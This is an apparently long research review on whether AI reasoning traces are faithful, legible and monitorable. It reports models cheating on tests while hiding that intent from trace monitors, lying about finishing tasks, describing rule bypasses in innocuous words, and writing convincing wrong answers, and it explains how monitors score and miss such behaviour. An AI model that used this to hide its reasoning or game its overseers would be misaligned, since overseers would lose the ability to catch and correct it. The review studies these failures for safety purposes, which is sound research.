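In the third row, Alder is the only correct answer and the proof supports it, yet the vendor's name still determined the choice. When both libraries are safe, someone might object that the second claim fails because the proof doesn't entail Alder over Birch, but that objection doesn't apply to the third row.

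As the fourth row shows, the proof requirement stops the model from justifying an unsafe library, so the vendor's name can affect the choice only among safe ones. This is useful, but the developer still can't tell from the proof whether the name had any effect.

Kim and colleagues' experiments show that models can find a proof after the answer has been fixed. In some runs, the prompt told GPT-5 which answer to prove. When told to prove that a conclusion was true, GPT-5 produced an accepted proof for about a third of one set of problems, and the conclusion was true in about 89% of those cases. Lean checks such a proof the same way as any other. Outside formal logic, too, models often settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it, and they often don't mention the hints that influenced them.

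The prose around a verified claim can be even worse. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to explain some code and then make a claim that a program could check. They also trained the models' internal states during the explanation to encode the program's verdict, and a simple classifier could recover the verdict from those states 98.6% of the time. The claims were correct, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. The models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may not fail so badly.

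### Traces as computational state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) reply to Perrier in *State over Tokens* that a trace can be a valid proof of an answer without being the computation that produced it. They regard the trace as state, the stored information a process needs to continue. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person would write whatever helped with the next round, which might not include how they worked it out.

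Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate the 42 from the five earlier numbers:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but a reader can't tell from them which method it used. A different formula gets 42 by multiplying 14 by 3. If someone changes the 5 in the sequence to 6, the first method gives 44, while the second still gives 42. So two models could write the same correct sequence and respond differently to the same edit.

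A written step can be both part of the model's computational state and a good record of an intermediate result, as in the simple arithmetic that Kudo and colleagues studied. Levy and colleagues' conclusion that traces are not faithful explanations is therefore too sweeping. They themselves suggest that learning from human text may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense. They do show that a reader cannot infer that a trace is faithful from the validity of its steps.

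### When a program computes the answer

Perrier's position is strongest when a separate program computes the answer from what the model wrote. Suppose the model writes the rule "of the memory-safe libraries, choose the one with the fewest dependencies", and the program applies it to the data and returns Alder. The rule and the data explain why the program returned Alder, so the fourth claim is true by construction for this stage.

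The same may not be true of the earlier stage, in which the model wrote the rule. It may have written that rule because Alder would win under it, and it might have written "choose the fastest" instead if the prompt had named Birch's vendor. The developer could prevent this by setting the rule before the model sees any vendor's name.

In 81% of Perrier's certified runs, at least half of the operations in the typed program matched the model's prose. But the same model produced both texts, and they could also match if it had written both to fit an answer it already had. Perrier acknowledges that the traces in his experiments did not necessarily drive the model's answers. He suggests applying the method to a model's internal activations, which would be a more direct test.

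### Predicting what the model will do elsewhere

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help people or programs predict its behaviour. They asked 18 models to make and explain judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

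The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The overall conclusion was the same when reasoning traces were used instead of the explanations.

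So explanations carry information about how a model will behave, but most of the prediction errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The principle supports the first answer, so checking that argument alone would have revealed no error.

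More generally, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a reliable model and a compromised one can get identical results on every measure of their predictions, including accuracy, and still behave differently in use. Telling them apart requires evidence about how they make decisions. The proof that Alder is memory-safe provides even less information about the model, because it concerns only one answer. The developer would learn more by running the prompt again with the other vendor's name.

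### When a certificate is enough

This matters less if the user only needs a correct answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that users should base their trust in a solution on verification of the solution itself, not on its trace. Afroogh and colleagues similarly want experts to certify how well AI systems perform instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. How well this works depends on how much of what matters can be certified.

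A certificate establishes that a theorem is true if the formal statement is the intended one, but people may still want to understand the proof. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) points out that a human operator may need an explanation to follow a certificate showing that no plan can solve a problem. That explanation would not show how the model came to produce the certificate.

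For a software patch, a certificate is enough for any property that someone has specified and proved. But a proof that the patch prevents memory errors does not rule out a hidden way to bypass the login. Reviewers can look for that in the code itself, regardless of what the trace contains. The model's reasons become useful when the patch is too large to review fully, because a sign that the model was trying to game the tests or weaken the login would help reviewers decide where to look.

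No program can certify that a treatment is right for a patient, so a clinician has to judge the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that helps clinicians make such decisions. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion is that the software should let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A sound argument that the model built after choosing the treatment might meet this need, because the clinician can check it against the patient's records and the medical literature.

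A faithful account would not make the recommendation correct, but it would show if the model had relied on an irrelevant detail that could mislead it about the next patient. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and that specific explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the user study reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Only arguments both for and against the answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a single patient, then, evidence that the clinician can check is more useful than a faithful trace.

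The law sometimes requires a company to disclose what actually caused a decision. In a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a report from a technology law society, it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. On this reasoning, a sound argument for refusing credit would not be enough either if the system had not used it.

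Faithfulness matters most when a trace explains an agent's decision to act, because the same agent will go on to make other decisions. Suppose an agent deletes some backup files and proves that it had permission and that another copy exists. The proof may be all that its operator needs if the agent deleted the files to save space. But if it deleted them because they recorded an earlier mistake, the operator needs to know that, even though the deletion did no damage.

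*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls a trace faithful only if its steps causally determine the action, so that changing a step has the appropriate effect on what follows. Testing this requires changing the steps and observing the result, which the paper considers generally impractical as a direct training objective. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying an agent's tool calls to check whether its actions match what it wrote. In the backup example, the replay would confirm that the agent deleted the files and that another copy existed, but it would not show which reason the agent had for deleting them.

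## Legibility and what it costs

An agent could write its real reason for deleting a backup file in words its operator can't follow. A trace's legibility depends on the reader, and researchers have had different readers in mind.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a trace the top score for legibility if the person who asked the question could follow all of it without help. A confused argument can get full marks if that person can still follow it. A clear argument in Chinese scores zero if the question was in English. They score *coverage* separately, by whether the trace contains every step the reader would need to reach the same answer.

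In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a model's solutions legible to a checker, human or machine, if the checker accepts correct solutions and rejects similar-looking wrong ones. This practical test doesn't depend on how the model found the solutions.

Written reasoning, such as the jacket calculation, could become hard to read in at least three ways. The model may start to mix languages or use words with private meanings, it may leave out steps, or it may write a formal proof that a machine accepts but few people can follow.

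| Cause | How the trace might look | Why a reader gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | K vel M ti 54 | The steps are there, but the words have private meanings |
| Compression | 80, both discounts, 54 | The words are ordinary, but the steps are missing |
| Formality | `example : (80 : ℚ) * (3/4) * (9/10) = 54 := by norm_num` | Every symbol has a public definition, but few people know the language |

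The last example is written in Lean. The command `norm_num` has the software do the arithmetic, so the price after the first discount, 60, never appears in the text.

### Drift

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and the model's traces mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, the company first trained the model on readable examples. It then added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which lowered performance slightly.

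This drop in performance doesn't show that R1-Zero had invented a better language to think in. A reply to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about odd-looking traces, points out that the reward would also penalise a model for copying the shorthand people use to solve mathematics problems.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and found that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and cutting them off where they became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%.

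The R1 results have not held up. Jose had used a copy of R1 hosted by a company called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment on another company's copy and described the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original paper. The second copy also gave fewer wrong answers, 28.8% against 40.3%, so Targon's copy was probably faulty. Jose agreed that a bad setup had contaminated the results and that some of the original paper's claims lacked good evidence.

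Jose still thinks the models got some use out of their illegible text. The 53% figure is weak support for this, because cutting a trace short also removes everything the model would have written afterwards, readable or not. But nostalgebraist's result doesn't rule it out, because garbled reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning and less than clear reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues also found R1 easy to read. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the legibility of traces from hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions, and R1 averaged 99.2%. Qwen3 235B had the lowest average of the five models, 97.3%, mostly because some of its traces were repetitive or convoluted. These scores may be too high, because the researchers graded only traces that led to correct answers, and in Jose's data about 70% of the least legible R1 traces led to wrong ones. A language model may also follow text that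 a person would not. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limits of language-model judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

The best evidence of drift comes from OpenAI's models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of o3 from before its safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean whatever was grading or monitoring it from outside the test scenario. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests studied, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

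Noticing these changes took extensive manual review. A person would see that "disclaim disclaim" is odd, but someone reading about a game would have little reason to question the word "scoreboard". A monitor searching for "grader" or "reward" would also miss it.

The stranger words are also common. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites an earlier paper in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview, reports Schoen's estimate that words such as "vantage" and "illusions" keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time. In the remaining cases, their meaning is too vague to determine.

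Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes drift by default. In the same forum discussion, some argue that o3 is an exception, because traces from several other companies' models, including more capable ones, are much closer to ordinary English. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models on readable traces, as DeepSeek did with R1. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how each company trained its models. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues studied the question in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026) because they think monitoring traces could become central to AI safety only if more capable models remain monitorable.

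The later training of o3 complicates the comparison. Most of the repeated nonsense words seem to have appeared during safety training, which included examples of how to write a trace, while the shifts in meaning came earlier. So training a model on chosen traces can make its reasoning either easier or harder to read.

### Compression

The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, in tests included in OpenAI's system card. People can generally understand it, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute expects that some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as OpenAI's names for different levels of cyber risk. The tests covered single exchanges, but the institute also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become harder to read in the later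 turns of a long task.

A trace from Sol shows how much a few symbols can leave out. The question gave the speed at which one-third of a beam of unstable particles reaches a detector, and asked what speed would let two-thirds reach it. Speeds were given as Lorentz factors, which describe how close something is to the speed of light, and the starting value was 20. After some remarks about the instructions, Sol wrote only this calculation:

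20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2

A physicist who knows that such particles decay exponentially can work out where the logarithms came from, but most people can't. Sol may have avoided words here because the prompt required it to alternate capital and small letters, but the example still shows why a trace that is complete for one reader can lack steps that another needs.

Wording can have a similar effect even when all the words are familiar. On coding tasks that were impossible under the rules, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularisation, or dividing code into separate parts. Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader has to know the task well to see what Astra's description leaves out.

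Developers have a reason to encourage compression, because long traces cost more to produce. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. *The unintelligibility is ours* looks at how the model solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began in nearly complete sentences, then dropped verbs and spaces, shortened the animals' names, and occasionally wrote a few words in Chinese.

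The shortened names often saved no tokens, even though they look like an efficient code. "Dog" is one token, for example, while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names written out. The model also made a mistake in Chinese that people make when they type by sound and pick the wrong character. The post concludes that V3.2 was imitating hurried human notes and had not invented a new language.

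That explains the abbreviations and the spelling mistake well, but not the missing verbs and sentences, since leaving those out does save tokens. Notes in a human style can also be very hard for anyone but their author to read. If some of the shorthand saves no tokens, though, developers could remove it without making the traces longer.

### Whether weaker models can follow

A trace that skips steps is a problem for a company that uses a small, cheap model to monitor a large one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much of a strong model's reasoning a weak model can use. They gave the weak model increasingly long opening portions of a trace, had it continue from each one to an answer, and averaged its accuracy across all the portions.

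Suppose a weak model is given the first quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of a trace, and gets 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its answers right, an average of 50%. With a trace that leaves its important steps until the end, the figures might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, an average of 35%. The complete traces are equally helpful, but the weak model can follow the first one much earlier.

The study measured how much 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models helped two weak models, which had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, science and legal-exam logic. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, but its traces ranked 11th in helping the weak models. Overall, more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, though the correlation was only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can be accurate and still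 write traces that help weaker ones.

A trace might score well simply because it is long or states the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length and, in a separate test, used only the text before the answer. The rankings changed somewhat but remained similar in both cases. The scores also gave some indication of how well weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning. They were less informative for reasoning that relied on facts, which a small model may lack however clearly the trace explains them.

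Results for GPT-OSS-120B show how much the choice of reader matters. Emmons and colleagues used a strong model as judge, and its traces scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two studies used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a strong judge can fill in a missing step without lowering the score, while a model with a billion parameters may be unable to follow the reasoning.

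### Proofs that few people can follow

Every symbol in a formal proof has a fixed definition, so its meaning can't drift, and the proof leaves out no step the checker needs. For a person, though, the short version hides steps behind commands such as `norm_num`, and writing out every step may turn a simple argument into pages of detail. Readers usually want to know which idea makes the proof work. The checker's output doesn't show this, because the checker applies the same rules to the central idea as to routine algebra.

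An ordinary paper can raise the same problem if its authors used AI to write a proof they don't understand. A conference could respond by requiring every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

The conference would be asking for a person who understands the result and can explain it, which a proof checker can't provide. Such a person matters even when nobody doubts the result, because other researchers need the idea to use it elsewhere. But an author could learn to explain a proof well without knowing how the AI found it.

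Reviewers' time is limited too. A machine can check more formal proofs with more computing power, but a committee can't increase the number it understands in the same way.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train legibility directly. In their *prover-verifier game*, a large model called the prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier judges whether they are correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family.

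Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises against this verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it has to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it has to write wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

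The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, which learns to catch the tricks that the last one missed. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that this stricter verifier will accept.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how convincing a solution was compared with others for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for an average of 2. The last two are below average, so each earns −1 whether or not it is correct. The first two are above average by 2 and 1. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the prover gets −2 and +1 for them in the helpful role, or +2 and −1 in the sneaky role.

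OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* also tested whether people benefited. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The first prover tested was trained only to get correct answers. Its solutions became longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate, making nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

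After several rounds of the game, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those it had written before training, and the prover solved many more problems than before. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes, while later ones were sound apart from one small error, such as a phrase translated into the wrong equation. The contractors caught fewer of these errors over time, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. A company that uses this training method also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong answers.

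Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, possibly because it could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

### Whether legibility has to cost accuracy

The legibility tax and the small drop in accuracy from R1's language reward are the best evidence that developers have to give up some accuracy for readable reasoning. Both come from particular training methods, and neither shows that every method has the same effect.

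Kirchner and colleagues think their own figure may be too pessimistic because the prover had to use the same text both to find the answer and to persuade the verifier. A person solving a hard problem would normally work it out on rough paper, then write a clean solution. The researchers also note that they could have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, while the solutions were still readable, but they know of no principled way to choose when.

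Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train separate models for correctness and legibility. They first train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged and train a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a less capable system can check. Because the solver stays fixed, training for legibility can't make it worse at solving problems. However, the method requires a second model, and the translator could introduce mistakes.

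Other results also suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. The properly working copy of R1 was both more readable and more accurate than the faulty one. Some of V3.2's abbreviations made its traces harder to read without making them shorter. Kimi-K2-Thinking was highly accurate, and its traces were the most useful to weak models.

Extra length is a harder drawback to avoid. Kimi, R1 and QwQ all ranked in the top four for helping weak models, but their traces averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens and were often repetitive. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh. Part of the difference is padding that could be cut. But weaker readers need more steps explained, so writing for them will usually take more words even if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

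### A readable account beside a checked proof

For mathematics and software, a model could write a formal proof that lets the checker confirm the result is correct, and a separate plain-language explanation of the main idea for people. The proof would not have to be easy to read, the explanation would not have to be formal, and the model's own reasoning trace would not have to be either.

The account may itself be unfaithful, and whether anyone can check this depends on what it is supposed to describe. If it claims to explain the proof, someone can compare the two. Suppose the account of the jacket proof gives the second discount as 15%. The formal version contains 9/10, which means a 10% discount, so a reader who knows Lean can spot the mistake. Another program could also flag it by translating the account back into formal statements. That translation can go wrong too, but a reader can still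 check the account against the proof directly.

An account can also describe a stronger result than the proof establishes, for instance by leaving out a limit on input size. So someone has to compare the account with the formal statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

The proof does not help readers check an account of how the model found the result, because a model that copied 54 from an answer key could still supply a valid proof and a matching explanation. A translator that sees only the finished solution would have no information about the answer key.

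Summaries of raw traces raise the same concern. According to Techno 之王's article, the paper *Stolen Thoughts* extracted the raw traces of several leading models, compared them with the summaries shown to users, and found that the summaries systematically made the originals sound better. In the article's example, a complaint that a task was annoying became excitement about a challenge.

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, as many as 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute had intended to use such summaries for monitoring.

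Kirchner and colleagues see another reason to write the account separately. They warn that training a model's trace to please a reader could limit the model's performance and teach it to hide its intentions. With a separate account, developers can train the explanation for clarity and leave the trace alone. An investigator who suspects the account is misleading can then compare it with the original trace, if the developer has kept the trace and the investigator can read it.

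## What training does to traces, and how well monitors can use them

A reward meant only for the answer can also change the reasoning written before it, which makes it hard to train a model without altering its traces. Some of these changes are harmless, but others hide misbehaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure how much a monitor can still learn from the trace.

### Scoring monitorability

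Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, turned monitorability into a number. A language model acts as the monitor and answers a question about another model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. The score is

(share of bad cases caught) × (share of good cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

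| Monitor | Bad cases caught | Good cases cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly good one | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in one run out of 100, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't change with how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

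But a company running a monitor also needs to know what share of its alerts are false. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and clears 99% of good ones, for a score of 0.98. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, the monitor correctly flags 99 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 good ones, so half of its alerts are false.

The score depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes an accurate trace containing everything the monitor needs, but in French, which the monitor can't read. The trace also doesn't have to be faithful, as long as the monitor can work out from it what the researchers want to know.

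### Three kinds of test

To calculate the score, researchers have to determine what the model did from evidence other than its trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the suite that Guan and colleagues built, which has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and uses three methods to determine this.

*Intervention* tests extend the hint test to more natural material. In one, a model reads a patient's symptoms and test results and predicts the diagnosis. The researchers then add the patient's own opinion and see whether the model's answers change. The monitor must detect when the opinion influenced an answer. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the opinion, even when this is false, so that it can tell the runs apart only by the model's output. As in the tests of looped models by Wang and colleagues, the score allows for answers that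 would have matched the opinion anyway.

The good cases in these tests are runs without the patient's opinion and runs in which the model saw the opinion but gave a different diagnosis. Runs without the opinion are usually easier to clear, so a monitor could do well on them and badly on the others. The score therefore uses the geometric mean of the two clearance rates. A monitor that clears 90% of the runs without the opinion and 40% of the others scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 on good cases.

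*Process* tests use problems with only a few known methods of solution. One asks for the speed of a muon, an unstable particle, given how far it travels and how long it lives. Experts listed three methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. If the model gets the right answer, it has almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should find evidence of it in the trace. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used a different method, because it may have made an arithmetic mistake. These tests therefore measure only the share of cases the monitor catches.

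In *outcome-property* tests, the result shows what the model did. For example, a task might require a program that runs faster than any honest solution could. If the program passes anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of the cheating.

### What monitors learn from traces and from actions

Monitors did poorly on the suite when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. They did much better when they saw only the trace, even without access to the answer or the model's tools, and generally did best when they saw everything.

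In all but one of the outcome-property tests, the researchers looked for misbehaviour that the monitors had missed and found only cases that they had probably mislabelled themselves. The exception was Flaky-tools, in which the model's tools fail or essential information is missing, and the model can admit this or lie about finishing the task. Some traces there gave no sign of the lie. Such a lie takes little or no reasoning, so the result fits the argument that monitors work best when a model has to reason in its trace in order to misbehave. Monitors also did very badly on a test of whether models agree with users about who was to blame in a personal conflict.

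Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore make a system easier to oversee by having it write more, though this takes more computation. Among models OpenAI trained at different sizes, a small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability from switching to the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. It trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

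Questioning the model after it had answered also helped. The researchers asked whether it had used the hint or done anything questionable, and let the monitor read the trace the model wrote before replying. Mehta's models said yes to almost any such question, but doing that here wouldn't improve the score, which penalises false alarms. The new traces gave the monitor more information than the replies alone.

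Most companies outside OpenAI didn't provide raw traces, so the only models from other companies in the comparison were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Claude's traces were the least informative of any model tested, although monitors could learn a relatively large amount from its actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read traces from their own family more easily.

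### When rewards teach a model to leave things out

A developer who sees a model plan in its trace to cheat might penalise traces that mention cheating. Suppose the model is repairing code and earns 1 point when the tests pass. Honest repairs pass 40% of the time and cheating passes 95%. The developer deducts 0.6 points for any trace that mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after the penalty |
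|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code honestly | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the penalty, honest work gets a higher reward than open cheating, but silent cheating gets the highest. Baker and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, found that models respond much as this example suggests. A little training against a trace monitor reduced cheating, but with more training the model kept cheating and its traces no longer showed the intent to cheat.

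Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026 that developers could predict this effect by comparing the reward for the trace with the reward for the answer. In the code example the two conflict, because the trace must not mention the method of passing the tests that earns the most reward. A penalty for switching languages would be *orthogonal*, because it would neither help nor hinder the model in describing what it does. A reward for writing down intermediate results that the repair needs would be *aligned* with the reward for passing. The researchers predicted that only conflicting rewards would make a model harder to monitor, and their training experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards do.

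Guan and colleagues deliberately used rewards of this kind to check that their suite would detect the damage. They trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini to write traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because the traces got much shorter. Trace length then levelled off, but monitorability kept falling, and some traces eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

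In a second run, the researchers penalised traces only for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating to earn a reward. Monitorability fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible programming tasks. They suspect that the effect was small because these topics seldom came up in training. A narrow mistake in the rewards may therefore reduce monitorability in only a few evaluations, and a developer who runs just a few tests could easily miss it.

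### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers can try to avoid the problem by never grading the trace, but Drori and colleagues argue in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) that this isn't always enough. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking traces too. The model also reads its trace before it answers, so if a trace that never mentions cheating is more likely to lead to an acceptable-looking answer, training will reinforce that trace even though nobody graded it.

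The effect of training on traces depends on how the answer is graded. How innocent an answer sounds makes no difference to a program that compares a number with the known result, but it might affect the grade a model gives a report. Guan and colleagues tracked two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. The changes largely followed the length of the traces. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially harm monitorability, but warned that two runs are little evidence and that larger runs might harm it.

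*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise reports that training on checkable answers can make traces easier to monitor, and examines whether the improvement extends to other kinds of tasks. A plausible reason is that a model writes down more of its work as it learns to solve problems in writing. If so, the benefit would shrink once the model no longer needed to write that work down.

OpenAI has also graded traces by mistake during training. It investigated the affected models itself and concluded that the training was unlikely to have made them substantially harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer found the evidence mostly reassuring and judged that it removed 80% of the extra concern about risk that the incident would otherwise have caused.

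### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could also train a model to write traces that are easier to monitor, but a model rewarded for satisfying a particular monitor may learn to fool it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method, developed with Louizos and Krueger, that uses no monitor and no labels. After the usual training, the method rewards the model for traces that carry information about its own output.

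They measure this as mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often. A reader who hasn't seen the trace has one bit of uncertainty. If every trace reads "let me think about this", the uncertainty stays at one bit, so the traces carry no information about the output. If the traces let the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the traces carry about 0.53 bits.

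The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors because of compression, training against a monitor, or training on specially written documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this damage, the new training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

The reward depends on how well a reader can predict what the model will do, which is often enough for a monitor that has to stop a harmful action. It doesn't directly reward the model for disclosing why. The backfilled jacket trace would earn a high reward because anyone who reads the steps can predict the answer 54, even though the answer key appears nowhere in them. Jia and colleagues used CoT Gradient for a different part of the problem, making answers depend on traces.

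### How well models can control their traces

To mislead a monitor, a model would have to control what it writes while still solving its task. Researchers measure this ability, called *controllability*, by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its trace, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. CoT-Control, the standard test, has more than 13,000 such tasks.

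In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' failure to control their reasoning as good news for safety. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the 13 models tested followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. The results were reassuring because a model that can't keep capital letters out of its trace when asked seems unlikely to be able to keep a plan out.

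Low controllability does not guarantee disclosure, however. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 left most hints out of their traces without being asked to. The March result suggests that deliberate concealment is less likely, but it does not address omissions that a model makes without trying.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had far more control. According to OpenAI's system card, when traces were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, while Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. Comparing traces of similar length matters because shorter traces are easier to control and Astra's tend to be short. The improvement appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own test and found that Astra obeyed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, although control still weakened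 considerably over long stretches of reasoning.

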